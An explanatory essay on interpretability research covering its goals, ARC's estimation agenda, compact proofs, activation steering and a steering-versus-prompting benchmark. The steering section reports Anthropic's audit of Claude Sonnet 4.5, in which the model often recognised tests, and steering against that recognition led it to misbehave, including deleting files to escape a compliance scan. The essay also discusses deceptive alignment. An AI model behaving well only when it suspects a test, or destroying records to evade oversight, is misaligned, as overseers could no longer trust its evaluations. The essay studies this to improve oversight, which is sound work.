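# What interpretability research is for, and whether people can reuse the strategies AI systems learn

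## What interpretability research studies and what it is asked to deliver

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that studies what a trained AI model has learned and how it produces its outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from layers of simple units called neurons. They turn an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or a label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's history into three overlapping threads. Early researchers built models simple enough for people to understand, such as decision trees. As networks grew, other researchers tried to explain a model's individual decisions. In the newest thread, mechanistic interpretability, researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems and try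 to identify the internal computations that cause its behaviour.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

An ordinary program behaves as it does because someone wrote instructions for it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei gives the example of a food-delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer added that feature. If the tip button fails, the programmer can look for the faulty line in the source code.

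Developers train a neural network instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a design, training data and a procedure that compares the network's outputs with the desired ones. To reduce the error, the procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron influences another. After enough adjustments, the network can do the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase and calls such systems "grown more than they are built".

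In one sense, the file of weights contains all of a network's behaviour, since anyone who has the file can run the network. But the file doesn't state that behaviour as rules. If a network in effect refuses a loan to anyone with three missed payments, a reader won't find that rule written among its billions of numbers. The network produces the refusal by multiplying and adding some of those numbers, which also help produce many other outputs.

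A language model can describe its own method in words, but its description is unreliable. When researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the computation inside the model was different. One path estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Anthropic suggests that the two methods differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

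### The basic concepts

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input. Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Most interpretability methods start by recording activations.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform an identifiable part of the network's computation. Early work on image networks gives an example of both. Amodei recounts that researchers found one neuron that responded to wheels and another that responded to cars, and that the car neuron used the wheel neuron's output to detect wheels below the body of the car.

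Most neurons in language models turned out to be harder to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes neurons that activate in unpredictable patterns matching no human concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, though Nick Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Researchers who accept the explanation often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Amodei says Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

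A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They record the activations for inputs with known labels, then fit a function that predicts the label from the activations. Steering changes a model's behaviour as it runs by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one. The researcher replaces the activations *a* with *a* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction associated with a feature and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Anthropic once similarly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

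### Lipton's analysis of the motives

Researchers disagreed early on about what these tools were for. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the reasons papers gave for wanting interpretable models and found them "diverse and occasionally discordant". Standard scores are calculated only from a model's predictions and the right answers, so he argued that someone who wants an interpretation as well as a good score must want something the score doesn't measure. This is usually an aim that is hard to write as a formula, such as making a hiring system ethical and legal as well as accurate.

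Lipton listed five things people want from interpretability. The first was trust, which he doubted had a single meaning. If it means confidence in a model's accuracy, the test score already provides that. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether people would get them wrong too. Some researchers wanted to find causes, although a model trained to predict learns only associations.

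Others wanted transferability, meaning a model that keeps working when conditions change. One example is a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. That was true in the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

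The fourth goal, informativeness, is the closest to learning from a model. For example, a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to send a paper learns little from the name of a conference alone, because she cannot combine it with what she already knows. The last goal is fairness, which for Lipton includes giving people a way to contest decisions that affect them.

These goals can conflict. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose a simple statistical model and cited interpretability as a reason. But borrowers can change several of the inputs to its scores at will. For example, someone who keeps asking for a higher credit limit while spending no more than before improves their debt ratio without becoming better able to repay. Borrowers who understand the score can use such inputs to game it, which makes its predictions less accurate. Lipton saw a similar conflict in medicine,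 where a transparent model might win doctors' trust sooner but an opaque one might do more for patients' health.

His second contribution was to distinguish between meanings of "interpretability". One of them, transparency, concerns how the model works, and he described three levels of it. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance when mathematicians can prove that it will reach a single solution. By these standards, even a linear model, which weights its inputs and adds them up, can be opaque if it has thousands of inputs.

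Explanation after the fact, which Lipton called post-hoc interpretability, gives useful information about a decision without revealing the mechanism behind it. It might be a sentence of justification, a heat map over an image, or a set of similar past cases. Lipton pointed out that people are interpretable only in this way, since nobody can trace their own neurons. He also warned that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that were really discriminatory, and a system that developers tune to satisfy its audience may give similarly misleading reasons. Later evidence supports his warning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites experiments in which heat maps still looked plausible after researchers had scrambled the network's weights.

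### Attempts at a definition

Some later writers tried to define interpretability better, and others gave up on defining it. The essay *EIS II*, part of the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, says its author drafted a definition covering any method that helps to predict or describe something new about a system, and then stopped caring about definitions. It explains why with a parable based on a real incident in 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice studies the network's neurons and publishes a detailed hypothesis about the fault, but an edit based on it makes the model label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that few Black people appear in the training data, and retraining on better data mostly fixes the problem. The essay concludes that, for an engineer, interpretability tools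 compete with every other way of getting the job done. The textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* also calls interpretability a means to an end, and lists three ends: improving a model, justifying it to others, and discovering insights.

Researchers are still trying to define interpretability. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) offers a definition that covers a model's mechanisms as well as matters such as whether outsiders can query the model and whether anyone could retrain it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding how a network decides as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it.

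The definition in *EIS II* is wide enough to include nearly all of machine learning. One way to narrow it is to count a method as interpretability only if it reaches its result through something a person learns, even if software does most of the work and the person only decides what to ask. This would exclude a better training algorithm that makes a model more accurate without teaching anyone anything about the model. Because people can feel that they understand a model when they do not, the method should also be judged by whether it lets them do something they could not do before.

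### Four goals and their tests

What people hope to be able to do falls under four heads.

Prediction means saying in advance what a model will do in situations where nobody has tried it. Running the model is easier when the exact input is available, so prediction matters most for situations we can describe only in outline. Researchers can test it by scoring forecasts against what the model then does and comparing them with forecasts from people who never looked inside the model. In a harder test, someone has to write an input that will produce a given behaviour, with no access to the model while writing it.

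Control means deliberately changing what a model does. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose that a control method should produce the intended change, preserve unrelated abilities, and beat ordinary alternatives such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. They complain that researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with one another.

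Explaining a behaviour means identifying the computation that produces it. Researchers judge an explanation by its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. They test this by altering the component the explanation identifies and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. For example, Anthropic's researchers believed that Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

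The fourth goal is knowledge people can reuse. A person learns a strategy (a general way of choosing actions or answers that works across many cases) from an AI system and applies it to new cases without the system's help. Only a test on people can show success. Researchers measure how well participants do on unfamiliar cases, teach them what the model has learned, and measure again, ideally comparing them with a group that had the same practice without the lesson. Orgad and colleagues list learning from superhuman models as a separate aim, and note that an explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to its reader.

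There is a formal way to see why these goals come apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation *e* as a simplified stand-in for the system *C*, and scores it by its average error over the questions someone wants answered:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here *q* is a question about the system, *q(C)* is the true answer, *S*ₑ*(q)* is the stand-in's answer, and *D* measures the gap between them. The symbol μ stands for the choice of questions and the weight each one gets. Description requires questions about the model's ordinary behaviour, prediction requires questions about new kinds of input, and control requires questions about what would happen if someone changed the internals. Changing μ can change which explanation is best, so no explanation is correct for every purpose. The framework is not meant for some cases,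 including studies of what people understand, so the formula does not cover the fourth goal.

### One finding, four verdicts

Lending is a case where the goals can be compared. Amodei notes that the law requires explanations for mortgage decisions, and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the reason for it. Suppose a bank runs a network that grades loan applications and refuses those below a cut-off. A research team has address records for some past applicants and uses them to train a probe that predicts, from the network's activations, whether an applicant moved house in the past year. The application form does not include this question, but the probe is right 93% of the time. The records also show that the network refuses 90% of recent movers and 20% of everyone else. The team reports that the network detects movers and marks them down.

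The bank is about to open in a city where a third of likely applicants have moved recently. It has no applications from there to run, so the team works from the finding and forecasts that the network will refuse about 43 per cent. The bank's own staff guess 30. Of the first thousand applicants, the network refuses 440, and the finding passes the test of prediction. (A clerk with the address records and a list of refusals could have made the same forecast without opening the network, which is the point of the parable about Bob.)

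Next, the team tries to help movers by subtracting the probe's direction from the activations as the network runs. This changes only four decisions in a thousand, so the attempt at control fails.

The explanation fails for the same reason. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output, and that has happened here. The grade depends on the age of the applicant's oldest bank account. Movers often have new accounts, but those who kept an old one get their loans. If the bank told a refused applicant that moving house was the reason, that would be false.

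Finally, loan officers learn to be wary of recent movers. Without the network, they then grade 200 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. They catch a few more defaulters than before but also turn away just as many additional people who in fact repaid, so they have gained nothing they can reuse.

### Two open questions

The team's work met the needs of the manager planning the new branch but not those of the refused applicant, so whether it succeeded depends on whose goal is used to judge it. Success in interpretability research also depends on the goal, so the first question is which goal should count when researchers choose projects and judge results. Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that reveals most of a model's problems. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious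 reverse engineering to solving particular problems directly.

The other question is whether the fourth goal can be met. The reason for hope, according to Sharkey and colleagues, is that an AI system that outperforms every tool people have designed in some science must represent something about the world that people do not yet know. They discuss microscope AI, a proposal to train a model in order to study what it has learned. The physicist Mario Krenn expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, and calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough to follow. Some evidence for this comes from chess, where grandmasters got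 better at puzzles after studying positions that carried ideas from the program AlphaZero, although it is hard to tell how completely they understood those ideas.

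## Predicting what a model will do

A prediction about a model's behaviour on untried inputs can be about a single answer, how often some behaviour will occur over millions of inputs, or how badly the model can do at worst. Amodei argues that as long as developers don't understand a model's internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour they never intended, and so they struggle to rule it out.

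Developers can already predict much of a model's behaviour without examining its internals. They run the model on a sample of inputs, count how often each behaviour occurs, and assume the rates will be similar on other inputs. This takes little effort and works well for common behaviour, so researchers who propose an interpretability method for prediction need to show that it adds to what sampling can predict.

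### Guessing a model's answers

In a simulatability test, a person tries to guess a model's output with and without an explanation of the model. Lipton used "simulatable" more strictly, to mean that a person could step through every calculation in the model. In *ConSim* (2025), the guesser first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a summary of the concepts that most affect the model's predictions. The guesser then sees examples with the model's predictions and, in some versions, an explanation of each prediction. Finally, the guesser gets new inputs without the predictions and has to say what the model answered. The score is the share of correct guesses.

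Hase and Bansal ran an influential set of these experiments on people in 2020. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits them with separating two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the guesser sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the guesser sees an input, the output and the explanation, and predicts the model's output for a changed input. For example, suppose a model rejects a recipe as unsuitable for vegetarians, and the explanation is that the recipe contains gelatine. If the gelatine is replaced with agar, which comes from seaweed, a guesser who believes the explanation will expect the model to accept the recipe.

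Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's output, on text and on tables of data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. A method that lists the most influential inputs helped with the tables, and one that compares each case with a typical example helped people predict the output when the input changed. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

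Language models are harder to test this way, because they write paragraphs and a guesser can't be expected to get every word right. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) instead tests what a reader would expect a new output to contain. An explanation is informative about a new input if it narrows the possible outputs to a much smaller set, and it is precise if the model's real output falls inside that set. Nobody can list every paragraph in that set, so the researchers break the reader's expectation into single pieces of information and check the output for each. Explanations helped more in predicting outputs for tasks that rely on skill, such as summarising news, than for tasks that rely on knowledge, such as giving medical suggestions. One plausible reason is that a way of summarising carries over to the next article, while a fact about one illness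 may not apply to another.

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second model to make the predictions instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a stand-in with the same architecture as the original model, gives it the explanations, and measures how much they improve its predictions of the original's answers. The justification is that, in earlier work, such scores correlated with people's judgements of how useful an explanation is.

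*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* finds that this shortcut can fail because a language model acting as the guesser can bypass the explanation. A capable model asked to predict another model's answer to a history question can answer the question itself and use that as its prediction. If the other model is right 90% of the time, the guesser will score about 90%, but that score won't measure how good the explanation is. Hase and Bansal had guarded against a similar problem with people by using equal numbers of test cases that the model got right and wrong. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, someone who knows all the right answers but nothing about the model scores 50%. A second safeguard is to have the same guessers predict before and after they see explanations, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does with both people and language models.

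### Failures too rare to sample

All these tests concern ordinary behaviour, where sampling is also at its best. It does far worse with rare failures. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one request in a billion, and its developer tests it on a million random requests. The chance of seeing even one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^{6}} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the developer would see a perfect record. A service that handles a billion requests a day would nevertheless fail about once a day. For a 95% chance of catching one failure beforehand, the developer would need about three billion samples.

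The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to estimate such rates from a network's structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan. Researchers would detect structure as it forms during a model's training and turn it into advice for an estimator, a program that calculates how often the model will do something unacceptable. They would then train the model to bring the estimate down. None of these steps would require an example of the catastrophe.

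The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the simple example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If someone studies the model and establishes that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of catastrophe. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

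The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If a single kind of input triggered all three together, catastrophe would occur once in a million inputs, a trillion times more often than the estimate. A few million runs would probably reveal an error that large, but weaker dependencies would go unnoticed and could still make the estimate wrong by a factor of thousands. The knowledge of the model's structure therefore has to be correct and include how the parts interact.

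### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is more modest than the example. It holds that for any network there is an explanation that allows an estimator to do at least as well as sampling at the same cost. Write *M* for the network's output on a random input, E[*M*] for its average and *G* for the estimate. For any chosen tolerance ε, the estimator may use about as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

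$$\big(G-\mathbb{E}[M]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M]$$

where Var[*M*] is the variance, a measure of how much the output varies between inputs. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, the budget is 10,000 runs. For a yes-or-no output that comes out "yes" about half the time, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error is 0.005, or half a percentage point.

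The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, its estimates must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the explanation gives reason to expect an average output of 0, but the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimator based on sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator uses 1 for those 100 inputs and keeps 0 for all the others, because there is no known reason for them to be similar. Winer applies the same rule to the network's components, so a correlation between two neurons in a hundred samples does not count as evidence that they are correlated on other inputs.

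This approach would make little sense for most purposes, but it suits the case ARC worries about most, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test and badly later. A developer should not then extrapolate from good behaviour in the samples. Looking at one neuron at a time wouldn't help either because, as Winer points out, deception would lie in the interactions between components. He wants to split the computation into simple pieces that cannot "conspire", which in practice often means writing the estimate as a sum of terms with no expected correlation between them.

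To explain why a method with this handicap should keep up with sampling, ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that is expected to output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. With an explanation that identifies those ten bits, the estimator can run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can run those and assume 50% for the rest, which is only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, the principle is only that the method can match sampling. ARC expects it to do much better on trained networks because they contain more structure.

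The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. ARC fixed this by making the network take a second input, a context chosen at random, and requiring good estimates on average over contexts. A short explanation can't store the answer for every context, so it has to describe something that helps with all of them. A further version requires that a procedure running alongside training can find the explanation in no more time than the training takes. That would roughly double the computation needed to produce a model.

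ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations. They may be as large as the network and just as hard to understand, because only the estimator needs to use them. If the programme succeeded, developers could predict what a model would do without understanding how it works.

### How far ARC has got

According to Winer, one of the best results so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks that pass numbers through successive layers of neurons. The algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, and it needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. That accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks. The center's researchers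 have also worked on small trained networks with two layers.

A network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, so success there tests the estimator but not whether anyone can find explanations. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* makes the difficulty of finding explanations its main objection. It argues that explaining anything interesting requires a way to decide how an explanation of limited size should divide its capacity, and nobody knows how to do that. A later reply to the post argues that the plan has changed and no longer seems to need such a method. ARC now imagines a family of estimators with increasing computing budgets. They should be accurate without an explanation when the quantity being estimated is effectively random, and they need one only where there is structure.

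The reply clarifies the target, but the hard case is still a trained model with a great deal of structure. Winer's own list of what is missing includes tools for finding structure as it forms and a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot, instead of random numbers. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

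Unlike an estimate, which can be wrong, a proof gives a guarantee. Researchers can also use the proof's length to measure how well they understand a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each one to output the largest number in a short list.

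Someone who knows nothing about how such a network works can still prove how accurate it is by running it on every possible list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or almost 17 million, lists, so the result is exact but the proof is very long. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, but that bound is useless. Understanding the network should let us prove a useful bound with a short proof. This network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. We can check the attention and the copying separately, which takes far fewer steps than going through all the lists.

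*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn an explanation into a program, called the verifier, which reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. They compare explanations by how high the bound is and how little computation it takes. An explanation that misdescribes the network leads to a weak bound or a slow proof, but it cannot produce a false guarantee because the verifier checks the actual weights.

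Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of understanding of the network. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, though the researchers describe the evidence as preliminary. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the network from the proofs.

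The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors. Real weights never match a simple description exactly, and the differences have no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst case. If 100 differences can each shift a result by 0.01, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1, in case they all shift it the same way. If they were independent and shifted it up or down at random, the typical total would be about 0.1. The gap grows with the size of the network, and errors in one part feed into the next.

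Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned the multiplication table of a mathematical group with 120 elements. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every entry, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. These networks are still tiny and simple compared with a language model. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic guarantees about typical behaviour. That would bring compact proofs close to ARC's approach, but they would then share ARC's problem of knowing when the leftovers really are independent.

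### The demand for predictions in October 2026

In October 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, demanded that interpretability researchers predict a model's thoughts in advance. They would have to forecast the steps inside the model, not just guess its output correctly. In an earlier challenge, he asked whether anyone would find, by the end of 2026, a useful pattern inside a language model, one whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006.

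Researchers were arguing that month about how well they understood AI models. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had reported preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that roughly 90% had one main function and only 2–4% remained unexplained. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

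Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can name the job of nearly every neuron in a model and still not know what the model computes by combining them. Predictions made in advance could show how useful the names are, and a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI did something like this on a small scale. One language model described a neuron. Another used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of the improvement since then to better tools and newer models.

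One of his own examples shows how a plausible name for a neuron can lead to wrong predictions. A neuron in Qwen responds strongly to text about the *Titanic*, and more weakly to passages that an automated tool judged unrelated. In many of those passages, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Anyone relying on the name "Titanic" would have predicted the strongest responses correctly but missed many of the weaker ones.

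How hard it is to meet Yudkowsky's demand also depends on which thoughts researchers choose to predict. Most people could guess, without ever having looked inside a model, that one asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas will represent "Texas" before answering "Austin". Far fewer would have guessed that Claude adds two numbers along two parallel paths, and Claude's own explanation, that it carries the one, would have misled them. A fair test would therefore have to compare the accuracy of forecasts of internal steps with that of guesses by people who know only the model's behaviour.

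### Is running the model enough?

Some critics think the goal of predicting a model's behavior is misguided. They argue that the way to find out what a network does is to run it, and that researchers turn to predictive accuracy only because progress on it is easier to measure than progress on the questions they care about, such as whether a model is scheming.

For common behaviour they are largely right. Ten thousand runs are usually enough to estimate a rate to within one percentage point, and no interpretability method is likely to do that with less compute on a large language model today. Accuracy alone is also a poor sign of insight. A guesser can score well by knowing the subject, and a proof that runs through all 17 million lists gives a perfect bound without any understanding. An explanation shows insight when it beats the best behavioural forecast that uses the same compute, on questions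 chosen after the explanation was fixed. ARC's principle includes the condition about questions, since one explanation has to work for contexts chosen at random, but it requires an estimator only to match sampling, not to beat it. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* welcomes the attempt to set a clear goal for a field that has often asked for "human-understandable explanations" without a way to tell when it had them.

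The critics' argument is weakest for failures too rare to turn up in a sample, and for models that behave differently when they are being tested. A developer can run such a model a million times and learn nothing about the failure. Tools that learn from observed behaviour may miss these failures too. *Predictive Concept Decoders* describes a system trained to read a model's activations and predict what the model will do next, with each prediction checked against what the model actually does. The system therefore gets plenty of training signal about common behaviour, but almost none about something the model does once in a billion requests. ARC's estimators would not need examples of the failure, but so far they have beaten sampling mainly on untrained networks.

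## Controlling and checking a model

Controlling a model means using a finding about its internals to change its behaviour, or to detect a problem and act on it. A developer might change the model by weakening a feature while the model runs, or leave it unchanged and use a probe to flag chatbot conversations for human review. Orgad and colleagues count a finding as actionable only if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made.

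In model editing, researchers permanently change some of a model's weights, for instance to replace one stored fact with another. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a developer can adjust it or switch it off at any time.

### How steering works

Suppose a researcher wants to steer a model's recognition that someone is testing it. She starts with pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in that respect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. She runs the model on all the prompts, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

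$$v = \frac{1}{|A^+|}\sum_{a \in A^+} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|A^-|}\sum_{a \in A^-} a$$

Here *A*⁺ is the set of activations from the test prompts and *A*⁻ is the set from the other prompts. As the model writes, a program adds α*v* to each activation at that layer. α is negative if the aim is to weaken the recognition of tests. If activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 2) on the test prompts and (1, 2) on the others, *v* would be (4, 0). Setting α to −0.5 would lower the first number by 2 and leave the second unchanged.

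Averaging cancels differences that vary at random from prompt to prompt, but a difference that runs through the whole set stays in the vector. If most of the test prompts happen to be about finance, the vector will also push the model towards or away from finance.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by drawing about 90% of their examples from a single topic. The score of a vector built from averages fell by 46%, and the vector pointed almost entirely along the topic's direction. They then kept only the parts of the vector along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. With the same skewed examples, the filtered vector's score fell by only 12%.

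The researcher also has to choose α. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. In between, a larger α usually produces more of the intended behaviour but makes the answers less relevant to the question.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic used steering to check a model before releasing it. One of its tests used 100 invented scenarios in which an AI agent has a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in none of them, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But the new model also wrote in more than 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test.

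An evaluator can't tell from this result how the model would behave if it took the situation to be real. Discarding the answers that mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because the model may recognise a test without saying so.

The researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside the model between an early version from the later stages of training and the final one. On the misconduct tests, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. One responded to false statements and invented terms, and made the model more likely to write words such as "fake" and "fraud".

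They then chose 14 vectors that might represent recognizing a test. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time and ran the 100 scenarios again. Subtracting any of the vectors made the model mention tests less often, and subtracting some of them also made it misbehave. The highest rate of misbehavior was 8–9%, but for most vectors it was either zero or 1–5%.

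In one scenario, the model has been passing a company's proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers subtracted a vector that contrasted being tested with having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

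Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also subtracted ten random features of the same size. This reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour.

The experiment can't establish that 8% is the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The figure comes from the most effective of 14 vectors, and the scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without badly degrading the text. In the file-deletion scenario, the steered model did not reason aloud about the deletion, which is unusual when a model misbehaves in these tests, so the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. Anthropic also could not rule out that some vectors mixed the recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, though none of the prompt pairs mentioned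 right or wrong.

Results on other tests varied. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. Steering raised its misbehaviour rate to a few per cent, still far below Sonnet 4's rate of over 40%. On scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned being tested only 10% of the time without steering, and it never misbehaved, even when steered. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement over earlier models.

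The researchers acted without knowing how the model recognised a test or how that recognition affected its conduct. They also checked, on an earlier version of the model, whether four of the features could predict misbehaviour without any steering. Among answers that did not mention a test, predictions based on the features were only slightly better than chance. The researchers could still show that the 0% was partly a product of the test and that evaluators needed more realistic scenarios, but they could not supply a correct figure.

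### Steering compared with asking

Prompting would have been a poor substitute for steering in that audit, because a message assuring the model that the situation is real might look like another sign of a test. In most other cases, a developer who wants different behaviour can ask for it in a prompt. Steering therefore has to compete with well-written instructions, and with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behaviour.

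Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, the methods that needed training had up to 144 example texts, half of which contained the concept. The researchers then gave each steered model ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the rest. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

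$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent essay about the bridge scores 0 if it is unrelated to the question. A separate test measured how well each method detected a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
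|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored almost four times as high as the basic steering method. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than any other method in the table. Similarly, the probe in the bank example found recent movers but could not change their grades. A probe's weights only have to separate two groups, and some of them may help by cancelling noise. Adding those weights to an activation changes numbers unrelated to the concept.

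The high detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914.

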